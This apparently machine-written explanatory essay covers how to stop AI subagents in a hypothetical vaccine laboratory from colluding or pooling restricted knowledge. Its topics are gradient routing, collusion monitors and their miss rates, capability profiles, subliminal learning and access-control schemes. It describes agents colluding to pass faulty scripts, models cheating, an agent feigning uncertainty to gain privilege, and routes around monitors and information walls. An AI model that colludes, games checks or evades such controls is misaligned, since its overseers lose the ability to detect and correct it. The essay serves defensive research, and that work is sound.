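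All of this evidence comes from settings that suit the method. The researchers chose tasks on which penalties fail, and they didn't measure how common such tasks are in practice. The monitors in the reinforcement learning experiments were simple rules with simple blind spots, whereas a developer might use a language model. The tasks in those experiments also ended after one response, unlike the long exchanges in which subagents might collude.

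### Routing without labels

In a blog post that Ward and colleagues cite, a researcher tried to do without labels for the model's own attempts. The researcher wrote pairs of honest and cheating solutions and averaged the difference in the model's activations between the two. This average is a steering vector, a direction in the activations that should correspond to cheating.

The initial plan was to use this direction as the monitor. It seemed to work perfectly, but so did a direction based on vampires and werewolves. Many of the cheating examples came from another model, while the honest ones came from the model in training, so almost any meaningful direction could separate them. In a fairer test, none of the steering vectors was precise enough to use for deciding which attempts to route.

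The researcher then used the direction only to set the starting weights of two adapters, so that one would be more likely to learn cheating. Nothing controlled the updates after that. The model cheated 52.9% of the time with both adapters and 19.5% after the researcher deleted the one meant to learn cheating, a reduction of about 63%. This result is much weaker than GRAFT's, and there is little evidence for it, because the final model still cheated only about 22% of the time when the starting directions were reversed. That is hardly different from 19.5% in a test of 32 problems.

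### What routing collusion would require

No published experiment appears to have used gradient routing to remove collusion between agents. Applying GRAFT to the vaccine laboratory therefore means extrapolating from experiments in which a single model cheated.

The laboratory might train the programmer and the reviewer together on scripts, some with planted faults, and reward both when the planner accepts the work. Each agent would have a retain adapter and a forget adapter. When a monitor flagged an approval as collusive, training on it would update only the forget adapters, which the laboratory would delete before using the agents.

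This works only if collusion appears during training in a form that gradients can confine, which isn't guaranteed. In *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026) trained small language models to set prices against each other. With a standard reinforcement learning method, the models did not reach a collusive outcome. They reached one only after the researchers added a separate table of estimated profits, which was updated by Q-learning and effectively chose the prices. A gradient mask on the language model would not have affected that table.

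Research on multiple agents has used the term "gradient routing" for a different purpose. Hao, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *After Cooperation Is Learned*, studied pairs of agents that had already learned to cooperate in simple games. In each agent's network, the part that chose actions shared features with a part that predicted future rewards. Blocking the prediction part's gradients from those shared features helped cooperation survive further training when the researchers scaled up the rewards. The mask depended on which part produced the gradient and didn't distinguish good cooperation from bad, so it could presumably preserve collusion too.

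The laboratory would also need a monitor that catches some collusion, but current monitors are unreliable. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026), a Claude Sonnet model that read the agents' conversations caught only 11 of 20 collusive runs, even when given examples. Classifiers trained on the activations of agents told to collude transferred only partly to agents that had come to collude without instructions. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) warns that such a classifier may be detecting the instruction to collude, whether or not the agent follows it. When agents could choose whether to collude, a classifier with a 1% false-alarm rate caught 45% of attempts.

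GRAFT's toy results suggest that a monitor can miss many cases of cheating and still be useful, but false alarms may be more of a problem. Suppose 50 of 1,000 approvals are collusive. A monitor with those error rates would flag about 22 of them, along with 9 or 10 honest approvals, so about 30% of the flagged approvals would be honest. The forget adapter would learn honest reviewing from those honest approvals, and the laboratory would later delete what the adapter had learned. Ward and colleagues tested monitors that missed more cheating, but not monitors that raised more false alarms.

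It may also matter which agent the monitor blames. If the programmer asks the reviewer to overlook a fault and the reviewer agrees, both have colluded, and the laboratory can route both agents' updates to their forget adapters. But if the programmer made an honest mistake and the reviewer knowingly let it pass, only the reviewer's update belongs in its forget adapter. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), language models given the log of a failed task identified the responsible agent in only about half of cases. Newer models may do better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) distinguishes finding the agent at fault from finding the exact step that caused the failure. GRAFT would need only the agent, because it routes an agent's whole attempt.

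Agents may collude tacitly without any one of them being to blame. Arslan and colleagues found that keeping the same two pricing agents together, rather than changing partners, raised their profits by 27% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits. Prices rose even when the agents couldn't see each other's prices and so couldn't punish a price cut. The researchers suggest that when both agents happened to try high prices, both earned more and learned to keep prices high. No single choice looks like collusion, so the monitor would have to judge the pattern over many rounds. The laboratory might find it simpler to change the agents' partners between tasks than to use gradient routing.

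Deleting the forget adapters would then change both the agent and the one it works with. The reviewer would have trained mostly with a programmer whose forget adapter was on, and might work badly with the changed programmer. The anchor tasks should therefore have the two agents practise together with both forget adapters off. These tasks should also leave no opportunity to collude, because rewarding collusion there would train it into the retain adapters. One option is to use scripts with known faults and reward the reviewer only for a correct verdict.

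If the laboratory could check every verdict in this way, it would hardly need gradient routing, because it could reward honest reviews directly. *PROVE* shows how well such training can work when the required evidence is clear. Routing would be more useful for collusion that the laboratory detects only some of the time. The laboratory could also combine the two approaches, as Ward and colleagues suggest for cheating, by using some monitors' verdicts to change the reward and others' to choose which adapter to train.

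## What a group can do when its restricted members share results

Agents can get around a restriction without colluding. Suppose the reviewer reports a security hole in the program that stores the laboratory's virus data, and the biology reader, answering a different question, explains which of the data matter most. Both have done their jobs honestly, but anyone who reads both messages knows which data to steal and how, even though the laboratory gave no single agent both kinds of knowledge.

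Vanagas and colleagues formally worked out how such restrictions combine. In their scheme, capability-gated deployment, one set of weights serves many users or agents, and software gives each its own capability profile.

### Meets and joins

A profile in this scheme is a list of levels, one for each control inside the model. Suppose, for simplicity, that a model has two controls, one for virology and one for cybersecurity, each with levels 0, 1 and 2. A higher level lets the model compute more. There are nine profiles, from (0, 0), with neither subject, to (2, 2), the full model. One profile ranks above another only if it is at least as high on every control. So (2, 1) ranks above (1, 0), but neither (2, 0) nor (0, 2) ranks above the other.

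Suppose the biology reader has the profile (2, 0) and the reviewer has (0, 2). The meet of two profiles takes the lower level on each control, here (0, 0), and describes a single agent under both restrictions. The join takes the higher level on each control, here (2, 2), and describes what a coalition has when its members pool their outputs. Two agents that each lack a subject completely can therefore, in theory, together match a model with no restrictions.

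The laboratory would miss this if it checked its agents one at a time, because each profile is acceptable on its own. It also has to check groups. Four agents can form 11 groups of two or more, and ten can form 1,013. But if a group holds no forbidden combination, neither does any smaller group inside it, so the laboratory only needs to check the largest groups that could plausibly pool their work.

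Vanagas and colleagues include a check on coalitions in the operator's optimization problem. The operator looks for profiles that remove as little useful ability from the agents as possible. Each agent must lack the subjects withheld from it and keep the abilities its job needs. For every coalition the operator considers possible, the join of the members' profiles must also lack any subject withheld from every member.

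This condition only prevents a coalition from recovering a module that none of its members has. In the laboratory's matrix, neither the programmer nor the reviewer has virology, so they must not be able to recover it together. But the biology reader has virology and the reviewer has cybersecurity, so the condition lets that pair have both. To forbid that combination, the laboratory has to add a separate rule.

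### How rank gating works

The controls in these experiments use rank gating, a mechanism from Rauba and colleagues. It acts on weight matrices, the grids of numbers that do most of a network's arithmetic. Rauba and colleagues replace a matrix W with the product of two others, B and A. This product is a sum of simple pieces, each made from one column of B and one row of A, and level *g* keeps only the first *g* pieces:

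W(*g*) = piece 1 + piece 2 + … + piece *g*

If a matrix has four pieces, level 2 keeps two of them, and level 3 keeps those two plus a third. Raising the level can therefore only widen the range of outputs the matrix can produce. The stored weights stay the same, so the software can run one request at a low level and the next at the highest level.

Removing parts of an ordinary model ruins it, so Rauba and colleagues first fine-tuned the model, training the full version and a randomly chosen lower level together at each step. They tested a model with a billion parameters on whether the brackets in a string match. At lower levels, accuracy fell most on the hardest cases and stayed nearly perfect on easy ones. In a smaller model, they found settings that reduced scores in chemistry, or in both chemistry and biology, but not in other subjects.

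They also tried adjusting the level for each request. One method started low and raised the level when the model was uncertain. It matched the accuracy of a fixed level while using less privilege on average. A group of subagents would need to use this method carefully, because an agent could gain privilege by appearing uncertain.

Vanagas and colleagues instead gave each agent a fixed profile, with a separate level for each of 84 matrices in the model Qwen3-1.7B. Each matrix had ten possible levels, so there were 10⁸⁴ possible profiles. They measured the effect of lowering one matrix's level at a time, then tried combinations of the most promising changes. The profiles they chose lowered the levels of only four or five matrices.

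With rank gating, a developer can start from a finished model, whereas GRAM requires the developer to assign each subject to a module before training. But GRAM's joins are easier to predict. If two agents have the virology module off, their join has it off too. With rank gating, two agents might lose biology through cuts to different matrices, in which case their join has no cuts.

### What held up on new questions

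Vanagas and colleagues tested rank gating on two models of about the same size, Qwen3-1.7B and SmolLM2-1.7B. They used questions from WMDP, a set of multiple-choice tests that serve as a proxy measure of dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They split each test in half, searched for profiles on one half and scored the chosen profiles once on the other.

The table shows how many percentage points each restriction took off the score on its own subject. A negative number means the score went up.

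| Restricted subject | Qwen3: search half | Qwen3: held-out half | SmolLM2: search half | SmolLM2: held-out half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 7.5 | 3.8 | 10.1 | 6.1 |
| Chemistry | 16.0 | 5.3 | 7.4 | −4.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 3.4 | −1.0 | 7.9 | 2.5 |

Most of the effects shrank a lot on the held-out questions, and two reversed. Even those that held up are small. The unrestricted Qwen3 answered about 65% of the held-out biology questions correctly, and the restricted version answered about 61%. Guessing would give 25%, so the restricted version retains most of its biology knowledge. The experiments can show whether small reductions add up, but they are weak evidence about what happens when an operator removes a subject almost completely.

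The restrictions were mild partly because the researchers wanted to protect the model's general ability. They allowed perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, to rise by at most 10%. No cybersecurity profile for Qwen3 met this limit, and the one in the table raised perplexity by 12%. The model also knew less about cybersecurity before the restrictions, so it had fewer correct answers to lose. Among questions the unrestricted model had answered correctly, cybersecurity was about as easy to suppress as biology.

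Stacking restrictions on one agent generally did not weaken them. Adding the chemistry restriction to Qwen3's biology restriction increased the loss on held-out biology from 3.8 points to 6.8. On the held-out half, a restriction got weaker in combination in only 35 of 180 comparisons, compared with 102 on the search half. The search half alone would have suggested that stacking weakens restrictions, mostly because of how the researchers had selected the profiles.

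They can also prove that restrictions still hold when stacked, provided that lowering a level never improves a score. This assumption isn't always true, since lowering a single matrix raised accuracy in 383 of 2,016 measurements, by up to 4.3 points. But the proof requires it only when comparing a combination with its parts. In those comparisons, the largest held-out improvement was 2.4 points, which was not statistically significant.

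Usefulness has no such protection. Suppose a model scores the right answer to a question 1.0 higher than the highest-scoring wrong answer, and each of two restrictions reduces this margin by 0.6. With either restriction alone, the margin is 0.4 and the model still answers correctly, but with both it is −0.2 and the model answers incorrectly. If every question were like this one, two restrictions that each left accuracy unchanged would together reduce it to zero. Vanagas and colleagues use this argument to prove that the harm measured for each restriction separately doesn't limit their combined harm.

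In SmolLM2, for example, none of the three restrictions alone changed the score on unrelated subjects, such as philosophy and law, by more than 1.6 points, but all three together lowered it by 17.1 points. This was the only one of the paper's main findings that was slightly stronger on the held-out half for both models.

An operator should therefore test each agent's complete profile. It may also help to design the restrictions together. When Vanagas and colleagues stacked restrictions they had chosen separately, no combination met the perplexity limit, but a joint search found some that did. GRAM may avoid much of this damage, since the models Roland and colleagues trained kept nearly all their performance on general text with every module off.

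All of these claims assume query access, meaning that an agent can send requests and see outputs but can't change its weights or its profile. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned their restricted models to see whether the knowledge came back, whereas Vanagas and colleagues accept that rank gating doesn't withstand changes to the weights. Their security claims also concern average scores, so a model that does no better than chance on a whole test might still correctly answer a question that matters.

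### Pooled answers and a single stronger model

Vanagas and colleagues prove that a coalition can do at least as well on any subject as its best member. The proof assumes that each member can pass a question to another member and return that member's answer, so the coalition can send every question to the member who is best at the subject. They also prove that the join is the lowest profile that ranks at least as high as every member's. They don't prove that the coalition performs as well as a single model running at the join, so their proof supports a weaker claim than the one they make, which is that a coalition pooling its outputs realises the join.

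Suppose the biology reader answers 60% of virology questions correctly and guesses on cybersecurity, while the reviewer answers 60% of cybersecurity questions correctly and guesses on virology. Together they can get at least 60% on each subject. But on questions that require both subjects, each might only guess, and the theorem would then guarantee the pair no better accuracy than guessing.

A single model at the join might answer such a question by combining both kinds of knowledge in one forward pass. The agents may do worse because they can only exchange text, or better because they can take several turns, question each other and correct mistakes. Vanagas and colleagues measured joins by running one model with the combined levels, and didn't test restricted models that exchanged messages. For Qwen3, three of the four joins were identical to the full model, because the restrictions had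 lowered different matrices.

There is evidence that a group can do much more than its best member. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) studied scenarios where no single agent had enough information to infer a sensitive fact, such as a person's identity or health. Another agent could still infer it by asking several agents harmless-looking questions and combining their answers. The experiment concerned scattered data rather than skills missing from a model's weights, but it shows why an operator can't rely on the best member's score. The join is a sensible warning of what a group might do, but it doesn't measure what the group can actually do.

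### Whether missing knowledge has to arrive in a message

Subagent access control works only if the operator can inspect every route by which an agent could get what it lacks. The easiest route is for a colleague to supply the answer. This always leaves a record, because the laboratory's software carries the message, but the record may reveal very little. The answer to a multiple-choice question with four options is a single letter, and an overseer who sees only "C" learns nothing, so the software should keep the question and answer together. If the biology reader sends a number for the programmer's script without being asked, there is no question to keep, and the overseer has to work out what the number does.

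An agent can also work out an answer from documents in its context. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 6.9-billion-parameter models that had never trained on the biology texts that were filtered out. A Claude model wrote a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract.

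The same models had resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of related text, so knowledge that takes a lot of training to restore to a model's weights can still be easy to supply in a prompt. But the test was easy by design, because each abstract contained the answer to its question. It doesn't show that a model without knowledge of virology could piece together a method from dozens of papers that each require background knowledge it lacks.

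Adding circuit breaking to the filtering made the models resist answering even with the abstract in their context, but no model resisted when the researchers also fine-tuned it. Circuit breaking would also be a problem for the laboratory's programmer, which sometimes needs to use a legitimate summary from the biology reader. *Deep Ignorance* suggests giving a model access to databases of dual-use knowledge only when working for trusted users. The laboratory could apply the same rule to subagents and log every document they open.

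### Learning from another agent's outputs

The last route requires training. If the laboratory fine-tunes the programmer on text that other agents wrote, the programmer may learn from that text, possibly including things a reader cannot see in it.

In 2025, researchers including Alex Cloud, who also worked on gradient routing, reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers and train a "student" model on the remaining lists, without showing it the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names the cat.

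The effect depends on a shared origin. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), transfer through unrelated data works when the teacher and student share a base model. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) restates a theorem that helps explain why. If the teacher and student started from the same initial weights, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, on average. Subagents that are copies of one model share that origin.

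Removing suspicious text may not stop preferences from being passed on. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that they also passed through faithful paraphrases of ordinary sentences. Training on the paraphrases raised a preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to the preference and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted it.

Researchers have also tried removing the tokens where the teacher and student would make different predictions, and an earlier study found that this mostly stopped the transfer. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) removed only the first such token from each example, and much of the effect remained. Its measure of the trait fell from 8.5 to 7.1 with 60,000 examples. The amount of training data also matters a lot, since the measure was only 2.0 with 10,000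 examples before any tokens were removed.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect was fragile. It occurred when they trained LoRA adapters of certain sizes and disappeared when they fine-tuned the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt. In one experiment, a model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before it was trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers. Afterwards, it did so in 50.4% of answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. This is only partly reassuring for the laboratory, which would probably train and run the programmer under the same prompt.

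These studies mostly concern preferences, and a preference for an animal is much simpler than a working knowledge of virology. None of them shows that a model can learn virology from lists of numbers. The theorem also doesn't directly cover a student that has lost a module, because it lacks some of its teacher's parameters. The more immediate risk is ordinary learning from messages that contain virology. Subliminal transfer seems more likely to spread a disposition, such as a tendency to approve faulty scripts.

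Starting from different weights seems to help. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) trained new models, with random initial weights, to imitate models that had undergone unlearning. The new models also lacked the removed skill, and they relearned it much more slowly than the models they had imitated. This suggests that a restricted model can pass on its useful behaviour without the traces of the removed skill that unlearning left hidden in its weights. This method doesn't help if the imitated model still has the skill.

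The laboratory can close this route entirely by never training one agent on another's outputs, but then the agents can't improve from experience. If it does train agents on each other's outputs, it should record which agent wrote each example. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests that tracking where data came from, and testing the model that produced it, may work where inspecting the content fails.

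*Selective modularity* replies that having to derive harmful information makes a model less effective and easier to monitor. This is most convincing when the agent has to assemble an answer from many documents, because the work takes time and leaves a trail, but a finished answer from a colleague may leave only one short message. The argument doesn't cover relearning, because that changes the weights. However, relearning is slow, and the operator decides whether the training happens.

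### Keeping dangerous combinations apart

The strictest remedy is never to put a dangerous combination in one group. The laboratory already forbids any single agent from combining virology with programming, virology with cybersecurity, or cybersecurity with oversight. If it applied the same rules to whole groups, the planner and the biology reader could form one group, and the programmer and the reviewer another, but no group of three would be allowed.

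A person would then carry an analysis plan from one group to the other and bring back the results. This protects the laboratory even if all four agents want to cooperate against it, as long as the person reads what she carries. If she doesn't, the two groups are effectively one. This arrangement slows the work a lot, because every analysis has to wait for her and the programmer can't quickly ask the biology reader what a column in the antibody table means.

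Separation of duty lets the agents stay together but requires two or more parties to complete a sensitive step. In a company, one clerk might enter a payment and another approve it. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended a similar principle for computers and compared it to a bank's safe-deposit box, which takes two keys to open. In the laboratory, the code runner could refuse any script that touches patient data unless both the reviewer and a person have approved it.

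This divides the right to act but not knowledge, and it fails if the required parties cooperate. Earlier experiments showed that agents can coordinate without being told to, so two approvals from copies of one model offer little extra protection. Requiring independent approvers slows the work down and leads to more wrong refusals. If each of two approvers wrongly rejects 5% of good scripts, together they reject almost 10%.

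A more flexible option is the Chinese Wall rule, which David Brewer and Michael Nash published in 1989 for consultants whose clients compete. A consultant may start with any bank's confidential files, but after that she can't open a rival bank's. She can still work for an oil company. Her permissions depend on what she has already read, so nobody has to assign them in advance.

The laboratory could put its detailed virology papers and its reports of security holes on opposite sides of such a wall. Any agent could open either set but not both. Unlike a human consultant, who can't forget a client's secrets, an agent can be replaced with a fresh copy that has read nothing, provided the copy doesn't inherit its notes. The rule makes agents less flexible, because an agent's first choice limits what it can do later in the task. A programmer that had read the virology papers would have to hand a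 security problem to another copy and explain the code from the beginning.

Two agents can get around the wall by reading one side each and comparing notes, so the software has to keep a shared reading history for every set of agents that can communicate. Brewer and Nash limited what a consultant may write for the same reason. The wall also covers only files. A model that learned both subjects in training already has knowledge from both sides, so the laboratory would have to count switching on a module as opening a file.

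Restricting who may message whom directly limits sharing. *Corrupting Ties* (2026), which studies how biased messages spread through groups of agents, represents a group as a graph whose arrows show who receives whose responses. Sending every message through the planner cuts the laboratory's 12 arrows to six and gives an overseer one place to watch. But the planner becomes a bottleneck that may lose details, and it can still pass on whatever it receives.

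Blocking one channel is not enough if information can take another path. Suppose the laboratory blocks messages between the biology reader and the reviewer. The reader still sends its findings to the planner, which uses them to instruct the programmer. The programmer then sends its script to the reviewer. To cut this path, the laboratory would have to stop the reviewer from reading scripts, which is its only job.

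It could instead limit what the reviewer sends back. If the reviewer is only allowed to approve or reject a script, it can still learn some virology from the scripts it reads, but it can hardly explain an attack to anyone else, and it has no code runner or internet connection of its own. But the programmer doesn't learn why a script failed, so it has to guess at the fault and resubmit, learning a little more from each verdict.
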